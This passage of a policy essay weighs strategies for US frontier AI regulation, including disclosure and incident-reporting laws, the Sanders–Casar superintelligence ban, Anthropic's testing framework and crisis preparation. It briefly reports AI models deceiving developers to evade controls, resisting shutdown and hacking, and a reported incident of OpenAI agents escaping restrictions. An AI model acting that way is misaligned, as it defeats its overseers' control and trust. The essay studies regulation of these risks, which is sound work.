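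Developers hold much of the relevant information. In a 2024 index cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 14 developers averaged 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about the effects of their models once in use. Wiblin lists questions he thinks Congress should ask the leading companies under oath, including which models they are training, with how much compute, and whether they have held back embarrassing safety results.

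Companies already publish some of this information voluntarily, but they can stop. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) pointed to a report that Google had broken a 2023 commitment to publish reports on its major new models. The center warned that the temptation to skip disclosure will grow as models become more capable, because a more capable model may earn more, so delaying it for disclosure would cost its developer more.

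This premise supports gathering evidence first, but disclosure is only one way to gather it. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed nearly the reverse order. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would make developers submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The department would then use the results to plan permanent oversight. Government tests would probably reveal more than companies' own reports. But Congress would have to begin with one of the most demanding rules, and according to the first premise it usually won't do that.

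### Early rules build agencies, auditors and supporters

Agencies need years to hire specialists and learn to use their expertise. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) therefore argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. It favours reporting duties partly because officials would gain practice collecting and analysing sensitive information.

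Current federal proposals would create several such institutions. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law and $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and license private verification organisations. The Act would also require a yearly report to Congress on whether those organisations remain independent of the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

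Auditors and verifiers would then have a financial reason to defend the law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the FRONTIER Act when it appeared. The history of other regulated industries is a better guide than anything in AI so far to whether such supporters go on to win stronger laws.

### Mistakes in a small law cost less to correct

Anthropic argues that methods for testing models go out of date within months, so a detailed standard in a statute could soon require the wrong tests. A short law with few duties gives legislators less to undo. California's data breach law is an encouraging example. Bommasani and colleagues note that legislators have amended it several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats emerged. The June draft addressed the same problem more bluntly: its transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress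 renewed them.

However, narrow laws can stay unfinished for years. Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, and four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Partial rules may also be easier to loosen than to tighten. The FRONTIER Act would let the new under secretary raise the coverage thresholds, which would exempt more developers, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no power to lower them.

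The premise also includes only the harm a bad rule causes and leaves out the harm a weak rule fails to prevent. That omitted harm may be much larger, especially if AI advances faster than legislators can pass the next rule.

### The usual order of rules

Advocates differ over details, but most of their proposals fit a common order.

**Safety frameworks and whistleblower protection.** Leading developers already write safety frameworks, so a law would mainly make their promises binding. Whistleblower protection belongs with such a law because many existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Anthropic proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework. An employee who exposed the lie would then be reporting a crime or civil violation, and existing protections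 would apply.

**Incident reporting.** Incidents can reveal dangers that a developer did not anticipate in its framework. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act of 2026, a federal bill, deals only with reporting them. Developers would have seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

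Independent auditors need a written framework to check a company against, and they use past incidents to decide where to look. Independent auditing also takes time to develop. Several commenters on a draft of the California report said that outside evaluators lacked common standards and access to the models.

**Pre-release testing or licensing** comes last because it needs reliable tests and an agency able to run them on every important model. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory federal testing under which the testers could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. Such a requirement would do almost nothing if the agency were understaffed.

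The FRONTIER Act would impose the first three kinds of duty in one law instead of one at a time, and would reserve the heavier ones for larger developers. Some advocates have also moved on to proposing later steps in this order. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would require outside evaluators and let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model.

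### How advocates choose what goes first

Cost to industry is usually the first consideration. Companies already have much of the information a disclosure law would make them publish, and incident reporting costs them little until an incident occurs. Winter and Bullock prefer measures whose costs fall mainly on taxpayers, because these give developers less reason to object.

Advocates also judge partial rules by how much the government would learn from them. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a set of workshop conclusions from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says that rules giving the government more information about frontier AI are "shovel-ready", while requirements on security and risk management are valuable but "not yet as ripe".

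Finally, partial rules differ in who would defend them if a later government tried to repeal them. Published frameworks help researchers and journalists, who are numerous but poorly organised. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive incident reports, which would give these powerful officials a stake in the system. Audits would probably have the most committed defenders, because auditing firms would depend on the work for income.

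These considerations can conflict. Audits produce useful information and create defenders of the rules, but they cost developers more and give outsiders access to company records. This helps explain why audits usually come third, and why legislators in California and New York dropped them.

### What a regulator could learn from a year of incident reports

Suppose a regulator's only information for one year came from incident reports under the FRONTIER Act's definition. Developers would have to report theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They would also have to report any case of a model deceiving them to get around their controls, if it happened outside a designed test and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

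The regulator could learn a good deal about how things go wrong by grouping incidents by cause and seeing which safeguards had failed. If two developers reported the same weakness, it could warn the others, since a technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. It could also pass cases to agencies that already have the power to act, and rewrite the parts of the reporting form that developers had misunderstood.

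The regulator would have much more trouble comparing developers. If Developer A detects and reports 60 per cent of its incidents and Developer B only 10 per cent, then 12 reports from A and 3 from B would mean that A had 20 incidents and B had 30. B would look four times safer despite having more incidents, and the regulator could not discover this from the reports alone. Under-reporting is a realistic worry, because Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

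The regulator would also learn little about rare disasters from one quiet year. If catastrophes struck at random, on average once every five years, about 82 per cent of years would still pass without one, so the regulator could not tell that rate from a negligible one.

Finally, incident reports would miss many dangers that had not yet caused an incident. A model that deceived its developer during a designed test would not trigger a report under the deception clause. Moran's bill would fill part of this gap, because it also covers evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack critical infrastructure. But a developer can report such evidence only if it has looked for it, and a regulator with no power to require tests cannot force it to do so.

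### Disclosure without expert readers

Critics reply that disclosure changes little if nobody competent reads what companies disclose. Some commenters on the draft California report doubted that the state had the technical staff, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible at all. Reading reports is also expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to handle mandatory cyber incident reports. Some scholars call the likely result "transparency washing", in which companies publish more without changing what they do.

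Bommasani and colleagues answer that publishing the information lets people outside government examine it. Journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and they can compare what a company promised with what it did. The government should also decide in advance how it will analyse the information and what it will do in response. Wiblin would also attach funding for the federal testing centre to a must-pass bill.

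The reply is convincing for safety frameworks, which anyone can read. It is less convincing for incident reports, which governments may keep confidential because they often contain security details or trade secrets. If they do, government experts may be the only readers, so a reporting law that doesn't fund staff would achieve little.

Expert readers would not solve every problem either. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, so a developer could comply by publishing a poor plan and following it. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* argues that the underlying problem is a failure of coordination, which more transparency cannot fix. A company that fears falling behind its rivals may keep cutting corners on safety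 even when everyone can see it.

ARI would have the government do independent checks itself at first, because no private market for them exists yet. Approved private firms would take over later. On that view, lawmakers should start funding government evaluators when they pass the first disclosure rule, well before they require private audits.

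## The case for a comprehensive law while the window is open

ARI's advice to fund government evaluators alongside the first disclosure rule departs slightly from passing rules one at a time. Some advocates go much further and argue that Congress should use a big policy window to set duties and penalties and empower an agency to enforce them, all at once, because it may not get another chance before AI becomes far more dangerous.

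### Why supporters want everything in one law

Congress rarely gets a good chance to pass a major law. Under punctuated equilibrium theory, a long quiet period follows a large reform, so whatever passes may have to last for decades. Supporters think 2026 brought such a chance for AI. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a "unique window of opportunity" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, because clear evidence of risk, signs of economic disruption and a public backlash had arrived together. Crowell & Moring cites a midterm exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. By the re-election test, that makes this window much more clearly open than the one in 2023.

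Supporters also worry that a weak law would use up this pressure. A legislator who voted for an AI safety act can tell voters that Congress has dealt with the problem, and companies can point to their compliance when anyone proposes more rules. The 1966 cigarette label helped tobacco companies in roughly this way, though one case doesn't show how often it happens. A voluntary deal might have the same effect. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump that relied mostly on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. The accord did leave room for later regulation.

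Some duties also have little effect on their own. An audit requirement, for example, needs a standard, qualified and independent auditors, and a penalty. Without a standard, the auditor can check only whether a company followed its own plan. Without enough qualified and independent auditors, the company can hire the least demanding one. Without a penalty, it can ignore a bad result. A legislature that passes one part and leaves the others for later may get paperwork that doesn't improve safety, which could discredit auditing itself.

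Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found this kind of dependence throughout a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Most of the framework's important duties rely on evaluation methods, definitions and certified assessors that do not exist yet. For example, its annual audit would not establish whether a company's public safety report was complete or its redactions were justified. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator so that someone can check.

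Khan's analysis supports designing the duties together but weakens the case for enacting them together. Congress can create an auditor, a standard and a penalty on the same day, but the auditor and the standard may take years to become usable. Supporters can reply that an agency with a budget and a deadline will build them faster than private firms waiting for a law that may never pass. That seems right, although a partial law that funded the agency would have the same advantage.

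Amodei wrote that if current trends continue for another year or two, AI could amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". After the 2026 midterms, the next regular federal window is the presidential election of November 2028, and a new administration would not take office until January 2029. If his forecast is correct, a Congress that waited until then would be choosing its first serious rules after the systems it most needed to regulate had arrived.

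### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill, which its sponsors introduced on 23 September 2026, takes the argument about time furthest. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, according to the sponsors' statement in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The ban would also cover any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The sponsors narrowed the bill's central definition before introducing it. The summary that Sen. Sanders's office had issued three weeks earlier covered systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

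The bill would also impose a temporary pause on less powerful systems trained with at least 10^25 operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

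The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring also lists breaking into secured systems and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. This ban could apply to some existing models as well as future superintelligence. The sponsors say AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have already hacked into other companies' systems, which might meet the criterion on breaking into secured systems.

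The bill's sponsors argue that they are only holding companies to their word. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes earlier commitments from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models outpaced their safeguards, and contends that none of them has taken meaningful steps to do so. The bill's 20-year maximum prison sentence resembles existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

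The pause is a clever answer to slow agencies. Under an ordinary law, companies can keep developing models while officials hire staff and write rules, so the public bears the risk of delay. Under this bill, delay would hold developers back, giving them a strong reason to want the department running quickly. But the bill also gives much power to whoever controls staffing. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty, and one who disliked it could fill the department quickly and approve weak rules.

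People worried about AI are divided over the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar acknowledged another objection, that an American pause without an international agreement would not stop developers elsewhere. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on such an agreement, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not one was reached.

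The bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress, and the midterms improved its chances only somewhat. Its sponsors had called it a starting point for regulation and said it should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats won both, but Trump could veto the bill, and the day before its introduction he had told the United Nations that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence".

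### Anthropic's proposal for aviation-style testing

Anthropic also wants a comprehensive law, but a very different one. It would be based on aviation rules, under which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Amodei proposes that frontier models undergo testing and auditing, and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail. He expects that the most powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but thinks Congress should not impose those rules before the evidence supports them. Sanders and Casar would now regulate AI in much the same way as nuclear materials.

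Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June with Amodei's essay, sets out the details. Its compute threshold is 10^25 operations, the same as in the Sanders–Casar bill, but its duties would apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework does not include a general pause. It focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

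A covered developer would publish a safety framework and certify each year that it had complied. It would issue a risk report at least every six months, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect its models from theft. It would have to start using an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and get access to the developer's most capable models. Its published review would go further than a compliance audit by stating whether the evaluator agreed with the developer's assessment of the danger.

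Anthropic is less definite about who could stop a release. It offers lawmakers a set of options, one of which would limit the agency to acting on specific violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place.

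The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Lawmakers could require it to go to court first, as Anthropic's later draft bill would. But if the agency could not act on its own judgement of risk, a lenient evaluator could leave it powerless. Anthropic recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers.

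Anthropic's framework draws on both sides of the dispute over sequencing. It covers most of what a comprehensive law would contain, but it would let policymakers begin with lighter enforcement and revisit that choice as models and evaluators improve. Putting both stages in one statute has a political advantage, because Congress could strengthen enforcement later without having to create the agency, define the developers and settle the reporting duties again.

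Amodei also explains why Anthropic did not ask for such a law earlier. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed useless duties and missed the real dangers. Amodei says Anthropic repeatedly found this problem in its own voluntary safety policy. When the requirements were rigid, the ones that mattered very little were likely to take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. Amodei therefore supported transparency first, and now argues that Mythos and other evidence have made the risks clear enough for binding rules.

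Supporters of partial rules could see this as a success for their approach, since disclosure came first and a stronger proposal followed. But the evidence about Mythos seems to have come more from Anthropic's own testing than from any disclosure law. Anthropic's proposed rules would also apply to its competitors, and a company that already tests its models extensively may find such rules cheaper to follow than a rival that doesn't.

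### How long frontier laws take to start

If AI is advancing quickly, the date a law takes effect matters as much as the date it passes. The delay between the two varies widely among recent state laws. California's SB 53 began imposing duties in January 2026, about three months after Newsom signed it. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that it would take effect only on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its annual audits begin in 2028, about a year and a half after signing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

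AI can change a lot in a year. After New York passed its law but before it took effect, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos. Sanders's office says the public then learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and cooperated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Epoch AI's projections imply that the number of models above the usual American compute threshold also multiplied over the same period.

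The legal process is slow compared with the technology, as supporters of a comprehensive law say. But heavier duties tend to take longer to start, so this favours a comprehensive law less clearly than they suggest. Companies already had most of the documents that SB 53 made them publish, while Illinois had to allow time for auditing to develop. A cabinet department would take longer still to build. Even a narrow duty can be delayed, as happened with the federal cyber incident law. Unless a comprehensive law comes with an immediate pause, a modest law might well protect people sooner.

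Fast progress also weakens the claim that windows are rare. Mythos opened one in April 2026, and the incidents of that summer brought AI back onto the agenda within months, well before the midterms. If models keep improving at this rate, more scares are likely, and each could open another window. Supporters can fairly say that the recent scares produced little, since the spring one led to a voluntary executive order and the autumn one to a voluntary accord.

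### Ways to shorten the lag

Lawmakers can reduce this delay by writing a law that tightens without another vote. One method is a capability trigger, which imposes a duty once a model can do a specified dangerous thing. The Sanders–Casar list of precursor characteristics works this way. So would a bill that Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce. Crowell & Moring says it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (designing more capable successors) until federal safeguards were in place.

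A capability trigger follows the danger more closely than a compute threshold, and it would not miss a small but dangerous model. But the capability has to be measurable, and Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, two of the things lawmakers most want to catch. A company could dispute any finding that its model had crossed such a threshold. Anthropic's framework therefore starts with compute and suggests adding a capability threshold later, when the compute needed to train a dangerous model may have fallen.

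Another method is to let an agency update the thresholds. Anthropic proposes reviewing which developers the law covers at least once a year. Agency updates are faster than going back to Congress, but still not quick, because American agencies generally have to publish a proposed change to a binding rule, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. Khan defends this process because an agency that can revise its rules is continuously open to influence from the companies that understand the technology best, and public consultation makes that influence easier to see and contest. If the agency can only raise thresholds, as in the FRONTIER Act summary, it can't lower them to keep up as training gets cheaper.

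Lawmakers can also schedule a review in advance. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill of 2025 would give the Secretary of Energy 360 days from enactment to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, according to the text on congress.wiki. The deadline would put the issue back on the agenda even without a crisis. But Congress could ignore the plan, and much of the evidence in it might be out of date by the time a committee acted.

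Sanders has tried to give such deadlines more force by attaching consequences to inaction. A bill published by the U.S. Senate (2026) in March would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted AI safeguards. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act applies the same principle to the department instead of Congress. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the new campaign group Irreplaceable, told the Associated Press that halting frontier development would give a slow Congress time to write a good law. But Congress would first have to pass the pause, which is at least as controversial as most of the rules it is meant to make time for.

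### An illustrative model

A simple model can show which parts of the argument matter most. The numbers below are invented and are not estimates of what Congress will do.

Suppose a comprehensive law is worth 1, no law is worth 0, and a partial law is worth V, a value between 0 and 1. Lawmakers can push only one bill in the present window. The comprehensive bill has a 0.2 chance of passing, and the partial bill has a 0.7 chance. There is a 0.5 chance of a usable later window. In that window, lawmakers would have a 0.4 chance of upgrading a partial law to a comprehensive one. If no law existed, they would have a 0.3 chance of passing a comprehensive one.

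Lawmakers who try the comprehensive bill first can succeed now or in the later window:

- It passes now: 0.2 × 1 = 0.20.
- It fails now but passes later: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.12.
- Total: 0.32.

Starting with the partial bill gives three ways to gain something. With V = 0.4, they are:

- The partial law passes now and lawmakers upgrade it later: 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.14.
- It passes now and stays as it is: 0.7 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) × 0.4 = 0.224.
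- It fails now, but a comprehensive law passes later: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.045.
- Total: 0.409.

Partial-first comes out ahead, but the result depends heavily on V, the value of the partial law. If V is only 0.2, the middle line falls to 0.112 and the total to 0.297, below the other strategy's 0.32. The two strategies tie when V is about 0.24.

If Congress gets no later window, or gets one too late to help, the comprehensive bill scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 and the partial bill scores 0.7 × V.

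| | Comprehensive first | Partial first, V = 0.4 | Partial first, V = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later window is possible | 0.32 | 0.409 | 0.297 |
| No later window | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Losing the later window removes the chance to upgrade a partial law, but it also removes the second attempt at a comprehensive one. The value of V at which the strategies tie therefore rises only from about 0.24 to about 0.29. Having only one chance is not by itself a reason to choose the comprehensive bill.

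The risk that a weak law would prevent a stronger one has a larger effect, but it is still not decisive here. Suppose a later window is possible, V is 0.4, and passing a partial law rules out upgrading it. Partial-first then scores 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.045 = 0.325, almost the same as comprehensive-first.

Supporters of a comprehensive law would do better to argue that V is low. If the main danger is a model that its developer will release regardless of its published safety plan, a disclosure law would do little to stop that. V might then be close to zero, and even a small chance of getting the power to block a release would be worth more. If the main danger is instead one that early warnings would help people fix, such as software vulnerabilities, V could be quite high. The odds of passage also matter. With V at 0.4 and a later window possible, the comprehensive bill would need about a 0.3 chance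 of passing in the present window, instead of 0.2, to be an equally good choice.

The model leaves out several things, including the possibility that a later government repeals or weakens the comprehensive law. The most important omission may be that lawmakers can seek a comprehensive law and settle for a partial one. With V = 0.4, an enacted partial law is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, counting the chance of an upgrade, and no law is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If a failed comprehensive bill still left a chance F of passing the partial one in the same window, comprehensive-first would score 0.32 + 0.8 × F × (0.52 − 0.15), and would beat partial-first if F exceeded about 0.3.

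California did something similar over two years, when SB 53 followed the veto of SB 1047. Falling back to a smaller bill within a single window is harder in Congress, where a long fight over the larger bill could use up the committee time and floor days the smaller one needed.

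## The case for preparing or waiting instead of legislating early or in a crisis

The strategies compared so far assume that lawmakers should pass something while a window is open. Several writers think that can be a mistake, or that advocates should put their main effort elsewhere. Their arguments are easy to confuse:

- Pushing bills too early can cost advocates the credibility and goodwill they will need later.
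- Lawmakers in a crisis reach for proposals that already exist, so advocates should use quieter periods to draft laws and form coalitions.
- Crisis laws tend to be bad laws, so Congress should keep them narrow or give them an expiry date.

These arguments can conflict, because advocates who keep a bill ready for the next disaster are planning to legislate in the conditions that critics of crisis laws distrust most.

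### Building institutions first

Two months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the political window ChatGPT opened had been too small for what safety advocates attempted. They wanted rules for models that did not exist yet, such as ones that could help with bioterrorism or escape their users' control. Leicht thought there was plenty of strong evidence for these risks, but that advocates had campaigned for binding rules before most people could see the danger.

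The main harm was to advocates' credibility. To justify heavy restrictions on future models, they had to describe frightening scenarios, and their caveats got lost in short meetings and press coverage. Some officials came to believe that AI-assisted biological weapons were a more urgent threat than the evidence supported. When later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates who had stressed the threat lost credibility.

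Early rules are also easy to oppose because they impose burdens immediately, while their benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen years later. Many critics of SB 1047 kept fighting it after Wiener's concessions, and Leicht expected them to regroup quickly against the next bill because they now knew each other and knew which attacks worked.

Leicht would have put the effort into the AI safety institutes, which had met much less opposition. Their staff can build expertise and a reputation, and their recommendations will carry weight once the risks are concrete.

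Later events support parts of this argument. The American institute survived Trump's return to office, with a new name and mission, while the reporting duties Biden imposed ended on inauguration day. But California enacted SB 53 a year after the SB 1047 veto, so the opposition did not block legislation for long, though it may have limited what legislators were willing to try. The claim about lost credibility is harder to check because Leicht bases it on observation rather than measurement.

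Leicht also conceded that the argument depends on AI becoming dangerous fairly smoothly, with visible medium-sized harms before any catastrophe. If danger arrives suddenly, there may be no warning and no second political window. Advocates who in 2023 expected a sudden jump should, if anything, have pushed harder.

### What 2026 did to the argument

Leicht's premise in 2024 was that the worst risks were not yet tangible. Since Mythos, that is no longer true of cyberattacks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) note in *The Next Mythos Moments* that even David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and a critic of most AI safety concerns, conceded that Mythos's cyber risks were "more on the real side". Anyone who opposed cyber rules in 2024 only because the danger was hypothetical no longer has that reason. Advocates who warned early about AI and hacking also look more credible now.

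The premise still holds better for biological weapons, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins treat as a future risk, but the exception for sudden danger now matters more. Mythos's hacking ability emerged from training it in software engineering, and they expect that training models for biological research could similarly produce dangerous abilities. Mythos was also fairly easy to deal with, because companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks could use a private version to find and fix flaws before attackers did. A few weeks' head start may have been enough for that, but developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take much longer. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can recall it.

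The government's response supports the other half of the 2024 argument, that officials needed more capacity. In early June the White House chose a voluntary review process. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions by the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that without enough technical staff, tests and agreed standards, officials in a future scare may have to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing.

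However, a US model-testing institute had existed since the Biden administration and did not prevent this. Expertise is less useful when no law establishes who decides or on what grounds. Leicht and Phillips-Robins themselves expect Congress will have to provide money, hiring powers, reporting rules and safety standards. They thought a major bill unlikely in 2026 and wanted the administration to build capacity without waiting for one. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht had already advised preparing to pass legislation soon after the midterms. This is very different from the 2024 position and close to Amodei's view that binding rules were premature then but are justified now.

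### Drafting laws before a crisis

Preparation can also mean writing the law in advance. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House that draws on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. They write mainly about international agreements, but much of their advice applies to national laws. Past crises have often produced new rules but not reliably good ones, and Chatham House attributes much of the difference in quality to earlier preparation.

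Its main recommendation is to keep "off-the-shelf" agreements ready. Its example is a treaty amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. American officials led the drafting of a full text years before countries agreed to the amendment in Kigali in 2016. This shows that a draft can stay usable until political conditions improve. The example is weaker evidence about emergencies, since no sudden disaster forced the agreement.

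According to Chatham House, a useful draft needs:

- A settled core: the parties have agreed on its scope, main duties and general approach to compliance.
- Removable parts: officials can choose the ones that fit the crisis and amend them later.
- An existing enforcer: officials can carry out the agreement without first building a new body.

Governments would postpone the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up, until they adopt the agreement. That makes drafting easier, but negotiators would have to settle those questions when they have the least time.

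Chatham House also recommends emergency powers that activate under conditions defined in advance. Officials could then demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system, subject to court oversight. Safety institutes would have a formal role in crises, and officials would rehearse with simulated emergencies. Setting the conditions in advance might have prevented some of American officials' reversals in June 2026, because companies would have known which test results would lead to which restrictions.

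Writers on forums and in newsletters have adapted this advice for campaigners. *The Need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports an "AI emergency playbook", and others suggest that each organisation keep a checklist for the few crises it considers most likely. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the newsletter writer gabsherm points to the bank bailout of 2008, whose terms grew out of a three-page proposal that Treasury officials had written months earlier. Similarly, the cyber incident reporting law of 2022 drew on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.

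In both cases the winning draft came from inside government, as gabsherm acknowledges, so an outside group needs relationships with congressional staff as much as it needs a good text. The cyber law's central term also stayed unsettled for years, which suggests that preparation may do no more than get a bill passed.

An AI law passed after a disaster will probably resemble existing proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, less closely than this view predicts. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examined seven major American finance laws from 1913 to 2020 and found that policy entrepreneurs rarely got their proposals enacted without substantial changes. The coalitions behind the laws were usually temporary, and almost nobody could have predicted which events would lead Congress to act. A prepared bill is therefore more useful as a starting point for bargaining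 than as a finished law.

### Wake-up calls that don't work

Preparing for a crisis pays off only if a suitable crisis comes. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, gives several reasons why it might not.

A politically useful shock may never happen. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing AI, the first serious harm could come from a determined group and be far too large to serve as a warning. Near misses rarely make national headlines. Job losses may build up so gradually that no single month seems alarming.

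A shock may also happen without anyone connecting it to AI in time. If a major cyberattack caused power cuts, questions about the attackers' tools would come much later, and lawmakers might tighten security rules for power companies while ignoring the AI models. The origin of a pandemic can take years to investigate, as COVID-19 showed.

Finally, the shock may draw attention to the wrong issue. A deepfake that caused a market panic could lead to a deepfake law and little else. Leicht thinks this matters because politicians form their basic positions during the first big shock, and later shocks change fewer minds. The suggested remedies are faster ways to trace harms to AI, and alliances with groups such as unions that would suddenly become influential if a different AI issue dominated the debate.

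Mythos counts against the claim about near misses, because it changed the White House's position within weeks without causing a catastrophe. The midterms fit the warning about wrong issues better. The exit poll question that showed strong concern about AI also covered data centres, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes hostility to data centres as a major theme of the campaign, driven largely by worries about electricity and water. A legislator could satisfy many of these voters without passing any rule on model safety. Jobs could divert attention too. Before the election, Leicht said in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that companies were already blaming AI for layoffs it had not really caused.

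### Finance laws after a crisis

The most developed argument against crisis laws concerns finance. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, an essay by the Yale law professor Roberta Romano, sets it out in four steps:

1. Congress passes major financial laws in response to crises, when it knows little about what went wrong.
2. It therefore adopts ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly.
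3. The laws contain mistakes, which are unavoidable because financial markets keep changing.
4. The mistakes are hard to correct, because so many people in the American system can block a change.

Romano's first case is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies. One provision made auditors vouch for a company's internal financial controls. Romano writes in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that Congress copied it from a 1991 banking law without analysing whether it suited public companies of every size. It proved expensive for small ones, and Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest. The act also required independent audit committees. In an earlier article in the Cato Institute's magazine, *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Romano found that none of the four available studies linked the committees'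 independence to better company performance.

The second case is the 848-page Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis. It required agencies to write about 400 rules, and they had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. Romano suspects that legislators delegate this much partly for political reasons, since they can take credit for acting and blame the agency if the rules fail. The act also left out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that Romano considers central to the crisis.

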